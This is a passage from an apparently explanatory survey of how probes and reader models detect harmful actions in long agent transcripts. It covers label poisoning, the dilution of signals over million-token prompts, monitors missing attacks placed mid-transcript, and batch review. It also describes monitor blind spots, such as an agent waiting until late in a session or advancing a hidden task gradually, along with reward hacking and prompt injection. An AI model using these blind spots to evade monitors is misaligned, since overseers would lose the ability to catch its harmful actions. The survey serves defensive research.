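The activations may explain why the instruction helps. For each source of attacks, David and Fomin computed the average difference in Gemma's activations between harmful and harmless prompts. These directions were nearly at right angles without the instruction, which raised their average cosine similarity from 0.18 to 0.90. A model can thus represent harm clearly but in a different direction for each kind of attack, in which case a probe trained on some kinds will miss others. This limits the LessWrong post's argument from existing knowledge, and may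 also explain why coverage matters so much in Checkervarty's experiments.

All of these held-out tests used chat prompts. A transcript full of commands, source code and tables would differ further from the probe's training data, even at the same length.

### Wrong labels

More training data can only make a detector agree more closely with its labels, which may be wrong. Random labeling mistakes are easier to overcome than systematic ones. If each label is wrong with probability η, regardless of the text, the best classifier stays the same but each example provides less information. The learner then needs about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many examples, or about 1.6 times as many when 10% of labels are wrong.

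More training data doesn't correct systematic labelling mistakes. Suppose a reader model labels the billing transcripts and always mistakes theft for a backup when the destination server has "backup" in its name. If a tenth of thefts use such a server, a detector that learns the labels perfectly will have a recall of 90%, whether it trains on a thousand transcripts or a million. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) warns that models trained on human supervision can likewise imitate human mistakes, and that the problem may grow as their tasks become more complex.

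Checking labels with another model can remove mistakes or add new ones. For *Protect* (2025), a set of safety classifiers for businesses, a "teacher" model reviewed the training data and changed about 21% of the original labels, mostly on harmless items that had been marked as failures. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) has several language models vote, and discards examples labelled unsafe if the models don't recognize the harm. This removes some wrong labels, but also removes examples of real harm that the models fail to detect. In the billing example, models that missed the mismatch between supplier A's approval and supplier B's payment would discard the examples a detector needs to learn to recognize it.

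Machine-made labels can work well. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* was trained on probabilities from a fine-tuned reader model, and did about as well as one trained on the yes-or-no labels from the synthetic data pipeline. However, the two kinds of label may share mistakes, since the same pipeline supplied training data for the team's reader models. In the single-token experiments, Qwen3 models labelled their own training data after reasoning in writing, learned to give the same answers without the reasoning, and then labelled the data again. This worked about as well as training on the true labels, but the researchers did not test it on harder tasks, where the model's reasoning might be consistently wrong.

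Someone could also corrupt the labels deliberately. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) considers an attacker who corrupts a share η of the training examples to cause a mistake on one chosen text. If the classifier family has VC dimension v and contains a perfect classifier, the best achievable error on that text is of order vη in the worst case. Collecting more data doesn't help if the attacker can corrupt the same share of it. A linear probe on 4,096 activations has VC dimension 4,097, so, ignoring constants, the guarantee becomes worthless once one example in 4,097 is corrupt, or about 24 in a training set of 100,000.

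Mistakes in the test labels also distort the measured results. *HaloGuard 1.0* reviewed prompts that public benchmarks labelled harmful but its classifier passed, and judged 77% of them to be harmless and mislabelled. If a detector appeared to have 90% recall and the same share of its misses were mislabelled, its true recall would be about 97.5%, assuming the labels on the prompts it caught were correct. The benchmarks' creators might disagree with some of the corrections, because the review applied the paper's own rules to its own classifier.

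Low false-positive rates are especially hard to measure with imperfect labels. If 1% of the texts labelled harmless in a test set were actually harmful, a perfect detector would appear to have a false-positive rate of 1%. To confirm a rate of 0.05%, a developer would have to manually check most of the flagged texts that were labelled harmless.

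## Experiments with probes trained on short texts and tested on long ones

A probe's recall can drop sharply on unfamiliar prompts, even when they are as short as the ones it was trained on. In a study published in January 2026, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes on unfamiliar prompts that were also far longer than the training prompts, at close to a million tokens each.

### How the Gemini study worked

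The probes read activations from the middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Their training set contained 3,175 prompts, none of them long: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation.

To make long harmless prompts, the researchers took real coding requests, had Gemini recall related code repositories on GitHub, and placed each request before or after the code. These prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, over four times the length of the billing transcript. The researchers made long attacks in a similar way, putting a harmful request at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository, so the harm was confined to one part of each prompt.

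The team set each probe's threshold on a separate set of validation prompts, which were also short. It chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error, and used the same weights to score the probes on the test data. The published totals match this formula:

error = (50·F + 5·M + 2·H) / 57

F is the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic, averaged over one short and one long dataset. M is the share of attacks missed, averaged over five datasets. H is the false-positive rate on harmless questions about security, averaged over two datasets. The error weights these rates so that one extra percentage point of false positives on long ordinary prompts raises it as much as 25 extra points of misses on long attacks. The researchers chose these weights because real attacks are very rare in their traffic.

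They trained each kind of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error.

### Results at nearly a million tokens

The table gives the results for five probes. The fourth is the one the team selected for its further experiments.

| Probe and aggregation rule | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False positives, long ordinary prompts | Overall error |
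|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention-weighted mean | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Linear, exponential moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| Attention, maximum of rolling means | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% | 38.14% |

The five probes perform similarly on short attacks, but on long prompts they range from missing nearly every attack to flagging most of the harmless text.

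The mean fails on long prompts because a short request barely changes it. For example, a 50-token request makes up about one part in 18,000 of a 900,000-token prompt. Attention helps only somewhat, because the probe learned its weights on short prompts. Weights large enough to make a passage stand out among 1,000 tokens are too small to do so among 900,000.

Cunningham and colleagues designed the moving-average probe because mean probes did worse on long inputs, and it does detect the long attacks. But it keeps the highest value its running score reaches, and over a million tokens, that score can rise by chance at many points.

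Changing the scoring rule on an attention probe had an even larger effect. When the team trained a probe with attention weights but scored the test prompts with the maximum, misses on long attacks fell from 87.88% to zero, and false positives on long ordinary prompts rose from zero to 43.97%. Attention therefore flagged too few long prompts and the maximum too many, although the paper introduces the maximum rule partly to correct attention probes that flag too many.

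The selected probe takes an attention-weighted average within windows of ten tokens, so the tokens in a harmful passage share weight only with nearby tokens, however long the prompt is. A single odd token also has less influence than under the plain maximum, unless attention gives it nearly all the weight in its window.

The 20-head probe adds up 20 maximums, which can come from unrelated places in the prompt, so the total tends to rise with length even if no passage is suspicious. A version with fewer heads flagged 7.76% of long ordinary prompts. The number of heads may not explain the whole difference between the two probes, since results for probes scored with the maximum varied widely from one random starting point to another.

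These differences seem to occur only when the test texts are longer than the training texts. On public datasets where the training and test texts came from the same source, ordinary attention probes did slightly better than the versions that used rolling means or the maximum.

### The part played by the threshold

All the thresholds in this study came from short prompts. Rules based on the highest score need a higher threshold on longer texts, so some of the false positives come from a threshold that was too low rather than from a weak signal.

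As a rough test, the paper's appendix repeats the comparison with an earlier set of weights, in which misses count for 1 instead of 5. Giving misses less weight generally favours higher thresholds.

| Probe | Long attacks missed, main weights | Same, earlier weights | False positives on long prompts, main weights | Same, earlier weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 100% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
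| Linear, moving average | 1.73% | 4.76% | 13.55% | 4.19% |
| Attention, rolling means | 3.03% | 9.96% | 1.23% | 0.37% |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 0.0% | 0.87% | 82.14% | 23.40% |

For the 20-head probe, false positives fell by 59 points and misses rose by less than one point. An even higher threshold might have made the probe usable. The comparison isn't exact, because new weights can also change which of the 100 trained versions the team keeps.

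A developer could instead set the threshold using long harmless texts. This would require scoring each text once, which takes far less computation than training on it over many passes.

### Training on long prompts

Kramár and colleagues also trained an attention probe directly on long prompts. It missed 1.34% of long attacks and flagged 1.17% of long ordinary prompts, for an overall error of 2.38%. Attention probes can therefore work on texts of a million tokens if their training data includes such texts.

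Training on long texts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, mostly because of memory. If each token has 4,096 activations stored at two bytes each (Gemini's real figure is not public), the activations for a million-token prompt take up about 8 gigabytes. The long training set didn't fit in the processors' memory, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out during training. They wrote a custom loading system that used the processors about five times more efficiently.

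The researchers then looked for a method that needed less compute, using AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs. The final one records the highest and lowest value of each feature over the whole prompt. Trained only on short prompts, it missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of long ordinary prompts, with an overall error of 2.53%.

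The paper presents this as evidence that a better design can replace long training data. The selected probe supports that claim better than AlphaEvolve's probe. According to the appendix, AlphaEvolve's search used error rates on long prompts as feedback, so long prompts influenced the probe's design even though its weights were never trained on them. The selected probe did about as well, beating AlphaEvolve's in 51% of simulated repeats of the selection process.

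The test data also differed from the training data in ways other than length. The probe trained on long prompts still missed 29% of the multi-turn attacks and 36% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

### Probes against language models

The study compared the probes with three Gemini models prompted to judge the same texts. In the results table, one probe, a rolling-mean attention probe scored with the maximum, has an overall error of 2.50%. This is lower than the error of the smaller Flash Lite (3.71%) but higher than that of Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.04%). The study's claim that this probe outperforms all three models contradicts the table.

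Under the earlier weights, the probe scores 0.95%, which is better than Flash's 1.32% and about the same as Pro's 0.94%. The ranking therefore depends on how heavily missed attacks are weighted. The team could also adjust each probe's threshold to suit the weights, whereas the language models only answered yes or no.

The overall error is a poor measure of performance on long texts. Under the earlier weights, an attention probe tied with Gemini 2.5 Pro on overall error, although the probe missed 92% of long attacks and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 13%. Flash missed 6% of long attacks under either set of weights and flagged 0.7% of long ordinary prompts.

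Small differences on long attacks are also uncertain. The paper gives the size of that test set as 1,718 in one place and 436 in another, but nearly all the published percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 231. If there were 231 attacks, the selected probe missed seven and the moving-average probe missed four. Seven misses out of 231 are compatible with a true miss rate of about 1.5% to 6%. The figures for the probe trained on long prompts don't fit the same test counts, so the team may have evaluated it on somewhat different data.

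A cascade of the selected probe and Flash had the lowest error in the study. The probe passed 8% of prompts to Flash according to the main text, but about 3% according to the appendix. The 95% error bars overlap for most of the settings compared. The probe's error bar reflects variation between training runs, while Flash's reflects the limited number of test prompts. For this comparison, the researchers tried many thresholds on the test data, which may make the cascade's error look slightly lower than it is, although they doubt that this is a problem.

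### Harm that is not in one passage

Each long attack contains one inserted request, so the results can't show how a probe would handle the billing agent's slanted report or its payment to supplier B. The results also concern inputs, and the monitored model's activations may differ between reading someone else's request and writing a harmful passage itself in a long output.

The study's multi-turn conversations come closer to cumulative or joint harm. Each attack begins innocently or ambiguously and becomes malicious over several turns. The harmless conversations discuss security but never become malicious.

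| Detector | Multi-turn attacks missed | False positives, harmless multi-turn conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 63.32% | 8.20% |
| Linear, moving average | 5.41% | 75.41% |
| Attention, rolling means | 26.25% | 11.48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.51% | 19.67% |

The selected probe, which did well on long attacks, missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks. The moving average caught nearly all of them but also flagged three-quarters of the harmless conversations, so it may have been responding to the subject of security as much as to malice. The training set had only 41 multi-turn attacks, and more might have helped.

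The long prompts are also artificial. A user might plausibly send a coding request attached to several repositories, but real long texts also include logs, contracts and tool results, which could set off a probe in other ways. Even on the artificial prompts, the selected probe's false-positive rate of 1.23% would be too high to use it alone. If one long text in 100,000 were harmful, only about one flag in 1,300 would be correct.

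### Later experiments on generated text

*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) trained detectors for hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. The detectors were trained on the activations of models answering questions from LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long factual answers. The paper's detector computes many features for each token, keeps the highest value of each feature across tokens, and combines those values into one score. On one model, it beat averaging by 8.1 points of AUROC when answers were limited to 256 tokens and by 12.1 points when the limit was 1,024.

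This is the direction the dilution argument predicts, but Fujikawa and Sato say that the comparison does not isolate the effect of length. The labels are also uncertain, because a language model judged the answers using only its own knowledge.

Taking the mean might hamper training as well as scoring. Suppose s of a text's T tokens carry evidence for a feature and the rest contribute nothing. The squared gradient of the score, which governs how far one training step can move the score, is then larger under the maximum than under the mean by a factor of order (T/s)². With 40 informative tokens in the 200,000-token billing transcript, that factor is about 25 million. This comparison uses the same weights for both rules, so it doesn't prove that a whole detector trains faster under the maximum.

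Other experiments favour averaging, or something closer to it. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tested probes that estimate whether a model's answer is correct. On most unfamiliar data, averaging over all the answer's tokens worked better than the other methods tested, such as reading only the last token. An answer that is wrong throughout has evidence of the error in many places, so averaging loses less of it. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) studied models that exploit flaws in how their work is scored. Signs of this behaviour persisted throughout the models' written reasoning, and each model's pattern over time was consistent across reasoning lengths.

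*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) found that probes based on the maximum tend to react to isolated keywords in harmless text. Its own rule is based on whether several windows of text jointly support a harmful verdict. At a 1% false-positive rate, this rule improved recall by 35.55% over strong existing probes. It would probably do worse on the theft of card numbers, where only one window contains evidence.

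Probes can also perform nearly as well as dedicated reader models on generated responses. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) tested ToRA, a detector that adds very little computation to the monitored model, on 813 unsafe responses.

| Detector | Recall at 5% false positives | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| ToRA | 83.6% | 5 tokens |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, a dedicated guard model | 84.7% | 7 tokens |
| SingProbe, an earlier probe | 71.8% | 7 tokens |

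At a 1% false-positive rate, ToRA's recall was within 1.5 points of the guard model's. The ranking was different on a second benchmark, where SingProbe reached an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.945 for the guard model and 0.928 for ToRA. None of these figures is broken down by response length, so they don't show whether the detectors would remain accurate on a 200,000-token response.

### Agents and repeated checks

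A probe could flag a problem at many points in an agent's transcript. In tests on agents, researchers often plant hostile instructions in the result of a tool call, such as a web page the agent reads, and run a probe at that point to detect problems.

*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) trained probes to recognise when an agent had read planted instructions. A language model then repeatedly rewrote the planted text, keeping versions that took over the agent. Without retraining, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.999 on Qwen3-8B and 0.992 on Gemma-4-31B. An agent may obey planted instructions even when its activations clearly show that it has read them, so detecting exposure is different from predicting a harmful act.

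Predicting whether an agent will obey planted text looks harder. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) had an agent attempt each test case ten times and used its activations just after it read the planted text to predict whether it would obey. A probe on mean activations reached an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold meant to cause false alarms in at most 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. At a 10% limit, the study's two main monitors raised false alarms in 18.7% and 20.0% of cases. Gao labels the evidence insufficient because Gao had planned on at least 40 positive cases.

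Repeated checks are part of the difficulty because each one adds another chance of a false alarm, as each extra token does under the maximum rule. If the checks are independent and each has a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% for ten checks and 64% for twenty. If the billing agent runs 500 commands in a night and a probe checks each one, keeping false alarms to 5% of nights would require a false-positive rate of about 0.01% per command.

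To address this, Gao sets the threshold on whole tasks. The billing company would record the highest score from each harmless night and set the threshold at the highest of those scores. If more than a share α of harmless nights would exceed that threshold, the chance that none of m recorded nights did so is at most (1 − α)ᵐ. With α = 5%, that chance drops below 5% at 59 nights. The company's five thousand transcripts would support a limit of about 0.06% of nights, however many commands each transcript contains.

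The calculation holds only if nights are independent and future nights resemble past ones, so it wouldn't cover the agent's first nights in Portuguese. It also doesn't measure recall. A threshold high enough to flag almost no harmless nights may miss most thefts.

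## Experiments with language models that read long transcripts

A developer who uses a probe can choose how to combine its token scores and can change the rule if it fails on long texts. A reader model offers no such control, because it does any combining of evidence internally before it returns a verdict. This internal process worked fairly well in the Gemini study, where Gemini 2.5 Flash missed only 6% of attacks in prompts of about 900,000 tokens. But each of those attacks was a request for help with a cyberattack, whereas the dangerous step in an agent's transcript may be one command among hundreds of similar ones.

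More generally, Chroma's *Context Rot* reports that 18 language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, became increasingly unreliable as their inputs grew longer, even on simple tasks.

### Dangerous actions among 800,000 harmless tokens

Martin and Roger, in *Classifier Context Rot*, tested reader models on transcripts of coding agents. These transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens, while earlier benchmarks for monitoring agents rarely included any longer than 100,000. They made long test transcripts in two ways. First, they added a malicious action to a command in a harmless transcript from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The action either sent the user's data to an outside address or downloaded and ran a script. Second, they joined harmless Claude Code transcripts onto transcripts from the MonitorBench benchmark in which an agent maliciously disables a firewall. The firewall attacks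 are subtler than the actions added to Claude Code transcripts.

The reader models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each received a list of harmful behaviours, the transcript, and guidance on legitimate activity, and had to begin its reply with "true" or "false". The prompt resembled one that Anthropic uses to review transcripts automatically. The researchers adjusted the prompt for each model until the false-positive rate on harmless transcripts was below 2%.

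When 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came before the firewall attacks, the models missed the attacks 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts. It is hard to judge recall from these ratios without the original miss rates, because a twofold rise from 20% to 40% would leave recall lower than a thirtyfold rise from 1% to 30%. The obvious attacks also became much harder to find, and none of the three models caught all of them in the long transcripts. Martin and Roger point out that an agent not quite capable enough to evade its monitor could wait until late in a long session before doing anything wrong.

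The true-or-false answers don't show why recall fell. A model might become less likely to flag any long transcript, harmful or not, in which case false positives would fall too. A developer could correct this by asking for a score and lowering the threshold. Or the model might become worse at distinguishing harmful transcripts from harmless ones, which changing the threshold wouldn't fix. Telling these explanations apart requires accurate false-positive rates at each length, which the researchers didn't measure precisely. For the same reason, they consider comparisons of one model across lengths more reliable than comparisons between models.

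Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which may miss fewer attacks at these lengths.

### Harmful sentences among harmless ones

In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) varied the amount of harm as well as the length of the text. The revised version, *On the Sensitivity of Instruction-tuned LLMs to Harmful Sentences in Long Inputs* (2025), tests Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral on inputs of 600 to 30,000 tokens. The detailed figures here come from the first version, which used Llama 3 and mostly shorter inputs. All the models in that version were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

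The researchers drew harmful sentences at random from collections of toxic comments, offensive language and hate speech, mixed them with harmless sentences from the same collections, and numbered them all. The model had to list the numbers of the harmful ones. They built 128 different inputs for each setting.

Ghorbanpour and Fraser kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones. The models then found fewer of the harmful sentences, and a smaller share of the sentences they listed was harmful, although they listed roughly the right number. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that a model can estimate how much harmful content a long input contains but doesn't have enough evidence to locate it.

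According to the revised version, sensitivity is highest when a moderate proportion of sentences are harmful, and lower when harm is very rare or very common. In the first version, macro-F1, which weights the harmful and harmless classes equally, peaks when about 25% of sentences are harmful. Recall on harmful sentences kept rising as their proportion increased to 50%, but the models also wrongly flagged a larger share of the harmless ones. The share of flags that were correct rose too, partly because harmful sentences were more common.

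Explicit harm was easier to find than implicit harm, but input length doesn't explain the difference. When Qwen 2.5 judged offensive sentences one at a time, it caught 87% of the explicit ones but only 59% of the implicit ones.

Finding every harmful sentence is also a stricter task than flagging a text. At 30 tokens per sentence, a 30,000-token input with 1% harmful sentences contains about ten harmful sentences, and a detector could flag the whole text by finding any one of them. The billing agent's transcript has only one thing to detect in 200,000 tokens, the copying command.

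### Longer reviews that reject more

In these two studies, longer texts led to more misses. Longer texts can also lead to more false alarms when a reader model has to approve an agent's actions before they run. The developer must choose how many planned actions to submit at a time, and larger batches save computation because each review repeats the instructions and the history.

Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, tested batches of one, two, three, five and eight actions. They took correct plans for agents that handle retail customers' orders and agents that use several apps, and made pairs that differed only in the last action. That action was either correct or a mistake that the software would have accepted, such as cancelling another customer's order or exchanging an item for a variant nobody had requested. Six models judged each version separately.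 The table shows the retail results for the study's main judge and for the model with the best single-action results.

| Actions reviewed together | Llama 3.3 70B, recall | Llama 3.3 70B, false positives | Claude Opus 4.8, recall | Claude Opus 4.8, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5% | 41.9% | 98.5% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 79.5% | 19.4% | 100% | 19.4% |
| 3 | 89.5% | 54.8% | 100% | 32.3% |
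| 5 | 91.5% | 80.6% | 100% | 74.2% |
| 8 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 100% | 100% |

Recall alone favors reviewing eight actions at once, but on the retail tasks Claude Opus 4.8 rejected every plan at that batch size, right or wrong. Han and colleagues score each batch size by recall minus the false-positive rate, which is 0 for a judge that rejects everything. For Llama, this score peaked at 0.602 with two actions and fell to 0.035 with eight. The decline was smaller on the multi-app tasks, where Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 0.658 with one action to 0.289 with eight. All six models did best with one or two actions in both settings. The retail false-positive rates are based on only 31 correct plans, compared with 200 for the multi-app tasks.

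Missing information explains much of the decline. If the billing agent plans to look up an invoice and then pay it, a reviewer who sees both commands before either has run can't check the amount against the invoice. When the researchers gave Llama the results of the earlier actions in each retail batch, its false-positive rate at eight actions fell from 93.5% to 29.0%, and its score rose from 0.035 to 0.490. On the multi-app tasks, the same change removed only 38% of the rise in false positives. Adding the same amount of meaningless text instead of results made no difference in the retail tests. The larger batches were shorter texts because they left out the results, so this study measures the effect of withholding information more than the effect of length.

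Han and colleagues also tested whether a better threshold would help by asking each model for a probability of error from 0 to 100. On the retail tasks, all six models ranked wrong plans above correct ones less reliably with eight actions than with two, so a better threshold would not fully fix the problem. On the multi-app tasks, only one model's ranking got measurably worse, which suggests that the others had mainly become stricter.

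### Where the harm stands in the text

A reader model's result may depend on where the harmful tokens are, unlike a mean or a maximum. Martin and Roger put the malicious command at different positions in the transcript, and the models were most likely to miss it in the middle. The effect was stronger without extended reasoning. In the firewall transcripts, one model's detection rate without extended reasoning fell to 5% when there were 500,000 harmless tokens before the attack and 100,000 after it. The detection rate of Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning fell much less.

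By contrast, Ghorbanpour and Fraser found that models generally did best when the harmful sentences were in the first third of the input and worst when they were in the last third. Mistral, however, did slightly better on the middle third in two of the three collections. They tested position only at 1,500 tokens, with a quarter of the sentences harmful, so their inputs were hundreds of times shorter than the transcripts in the firewall tests. The prompt may also have contributed, because it asked for sentence numbers in ascending order, and a model that ended its list too early would have missed harm near the end.

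Errors in the middle of a batch of planned actions were also harder to catch. Qwen 2.5 14B caught an error 24% of the time when it was the fourth of eight actions and 100% of the time when it was the last. The 100% figure means little, though, because the model also rejected every correct plan of eight actions.

Because of these differences between models and tasks, a developer can't assume that one position is always the hardest. A test that puts every attack at the end of the transcript could greatly overstate recall.

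### Reasoning, repeated checks, reminders and splitting

Letting the reader model reason for longer usually raised recall in the tests on coding transcripts. It didn't help GPT-5.4 detect the firewall attacks that had text added before them, and Opus 4.6 didn't use the extra reasoning it was allowed.

Another remedy is to run the reader model several times as the transcript grows, each time on everything so far. An action in the middle of the finished transcript is then near the end of at least one of the texts the model reads. Martin and Roger found that more frequent checks helped, but each added check gives the model more text to read. If the billing agent runs 500 commands spaced evenly over 200,000 tokens, a check after each command means reading about 50 million tokens, 250 times as many as one check at the end. A check after every fiftieth command reduces this to 1.1 million. A system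 that stores its computation on the text already read could avoid much of the repetition.

Repeated checks also add chances for a false alarm. In an extreme case from the experiment on planned actions, Han and colleagues rejected a retail plan if any of the five batch sizes led to a rejection, and all six models caught every error but also rejected every correct plan. Requiring rejections at three of the five batch sizes gave better results, but all six models still did worse than with the best single batch size.

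Reminders need far less computation. Martin and Roger noticed that the models could find the obvious attacks if the transcript stopped right after them, so they inserted a reminder to look for malicious actions after every tool call. At 30 tokens each, 500 reminders would lengthen the billing transcript by 7.5%. The reminders helped the models catch the obvious attacks, but not the firewall attacks with 300,000 harmless tokens on each side. A reminder probably helps a model notice a command that is plainly wrong when examined. Disabling a firewall may be a normal part of a task, so the model also has to work out whether there was a good reason for it.

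A developer could instead split the transcript and have the model read each piece separately, but this may increase false alarms. In the sentence experiments, Llama 3 caught 98% of toxic comments when it judged them one at a time, but it also flagged about 30% of the harmless ones. In long inputs, it found fewer harmful sentences but raised fewer false alarms. Splitting also separates passages that matter only when read together, such as the approval for supplier A and the payment to supplier B.

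A compromise is to have the model judge only the latest action or two, with the earlier record as background, as Han and colleagues did with their smallest batches. But for the billing agent, the model would still have to find the relevant approval 150,000 tokens back in that record.

Fine-tuning has so far brought only narrow improvements. Martin and Roger fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on texts of 65,000 tokens. Training on real transcripts with synthetic one-line attacks inserted helped a lot on the malicious-command test, which closely resembles the training data, but brought no statistically significant gain on the firewall attacks. They also trained the model on made-up logs, including one of company spending with a policy, similar to the billing company's own rule, stating which employees needed approval for which transactions. This training helped slightly with the malicious commands and made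 the model worse on the firewall attacks, and more varied logs didn't help. In the study of planned actions, a model fine-tuned on batches of one and two plans still rejected 93.5% of correct plans in batches of eight.

### When one transcript cannot show the harm

Improving how a monitor reads a transcript can't help if the transcript doesn't contain the answer. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, designed an experiment to distinguish failures caused by missing information from failures to use the information available. An assistant serves several customers, and one of them asks for an item from their own record, such as a delivery address. The monitor has to decide whether the value the assistant gives is the customer's own or leaked from another customer's record.

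The experiment has 40 kinds of record item with four interchangeable values each. Each test uses two different values picked at random and assigns one to the customer by coin toss. Leaks and proper answers therefore produce the same distribution of transcripts, so the total variation distance between them is zero. Xu measures balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless texts that the monitor passes. At a distance of zero, no monitor can score above 50% except by luck.

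To supply the missing information, the service runs the assistant again on the same request with different data in the other customer's record. If the stated value changes, it must have leaked. Some monitors also received an explicit rule to compare the two values and block the answer if they differed. The table gives average balanced accuracy.

| What the monitor received | Without the rule | With the rule |
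|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| The transcript and a second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The transcript and the customer's true value | 68.2% | 100% |

In the first row, the monitors with the rule had to imagine the second run, and the value they gave matched the real one only 1.2% of the time, mostly because they repeated the value they had already seen. They couldn't know the real value, but when they had the option to answer that the case was impossible to verify, they chose it only 12.6% of the time.

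Xu placed the same question in agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Monitors with a single transcript averaged between 49.6% and 50.3% accuracy at every length. With the second run and the rule, the average was 86.3% at 16 turns. Only two of the seven models, Mistral 24B and Qwen 2.5 72B, got worse with length, losing up to 39 percentage points between 2 and 64 turns. The other five stayed level or improved. Since all seven had the information they needed, the two declines are a sign of poor reading. Accuracy on short sessions did not predict which models would decline.

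Models also read short transcripts poorly. In another test, every leaked value was of the wrong kind, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. A 20-line program detected all of these leaks, while nine language models averaged 60.9%. Adding an instruction to check whether the value suited the item raised the average of seven models from 58.9% to 83.8%. The same instruction did not help when leaked and proper values were interchangeable, as expected if the information was missing from the transcript. Developers can use this comparison to decide whether to improve the prompt or collect more evidence. Xu does not explain the remaining 16 points, and weaker models may be less able to use the instruction.

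If the billing agent's report favours one provider, the company could run the agent again with the two providers' names swapped to help determine whether the report is biased or that provider really is better. If the new report still favours the same name, which is now attached to the other provider's facts, that would point to bias.

Such comparisons are harder when the wording varies between runs, as it normally does. Xu tested responses that could also leak something in a passing remark. Monitors that compared only the requested value caught 1.4% of these leaks. Monitors told to block any difference caught 90.4%, but also blocked 75.7% of harmless responses. The method's results also vary when it is applied to other properties. For flattery, where an assistant agrees with whatever opinion the user expresses, a second run and a rule gave an average of 83.9%, but one model stayed at 50%.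 The models in these experiments were fairly old, with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 among the strongest.

In an earlier version of the benchmark, the leaked value was the larger, higher or later one in 25 of the 28 pairs that could be ordered, so a monitor could do better than chance by treating large values as suspicious. The pairs were written by hand, and two language models had judged that a single transcript did not reveal the answer in any of the 40 cases. Fixing the mistake overturned three of the paper's findings. Developers of synthetic training data could easily make the same mistake, and a detector trained on such data could learn the same shortcut.

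### Harm spread across a text

The breach involving supplier B differs from Xu's leaks because everything needed to detect it is in one transcript. *Logic Haystacks* (2026) tests a more similar situation, although it doesn't study harm. Language models had to find the sentences behind a contradiction in simple English texts of up to 2,048 sentences, or about 25,000 tokens. The other sentences were hard to distinguish from the relevant ones but provably irrelevant to the contradiction. Performance was already breaking down at 128 sentences, or about 1,600 tokens at the same average sentence length. If reader models have similar trouble with approvals and payments, joint harm would become hard to detect in far shorter transcripts than an obvious malicious command would.

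The experiments differ in what a reader has to find as well as in length.

| Experiment | Longest input | What reveals the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Martin and Roger | More than 800,000 tokens | A short stretch of dangerous activity |
| Ghorbanpour and Fraser | 30,000 tokens | Any one of several harmful sentences |
| Han and colleagues | 8 planned actions | One action that conflicts with the request or the record |
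| Xu | 64 turns | A difference between two runs |
| *Logic Haystacks* | About 25,000 tokens | Sentences that contradict each other |

The mistaken actions in the third row are most like the supplier breach, because the software would accept each of them and only a comparison with the customer's request or record shows the error. But the text involved in that comparison is much shorter than the billing transcript. None of the five experiments tests a cumulative property. Even when half the sentences in an input were harmful, each of those sentences was harmful by itself, unlike the individual paragraphs of the slanted report.

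Some recent experiments spread the harm over several pieces of work instead of one long text. Xu describes a 2026 study by Stein and colleagues that combined evidence from sets of 10 to 600 agent transcripts to find abuse that no single transcript revealed. In another 2026 study Xu describes, Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland had an agent gradually advance a hidden task through a series of changes to shared code. Monitors that simply received more of the earlier history remained easy to evade. A monitor that tracked suspicious links between changes did much better, and adding it to a group of monitors cut the share of gradual attacks that escaped detection from 93% to 47%.

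## Results from red-teaming and from live traffic

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose the harm and where to put it. A detector in use also has to handle people who change their approach when it blocks them, and ordinary work that nobody thought to include in a test. Developers find out how well it handles these by paying outsiders to attack it (red-teaming) and by studying what it flags in live traffic.

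### What testers find that test sets miss

A fixed test set contains attacks written earlier, usually against a different detector. Developers who keep tuning a detector on the same set can also overfit it to those cases, which is why *Constitutional Classifiers++* recommends regular red-teaming by people alongside automated tests. Many tests also consist of single prompts. Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that such tests may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

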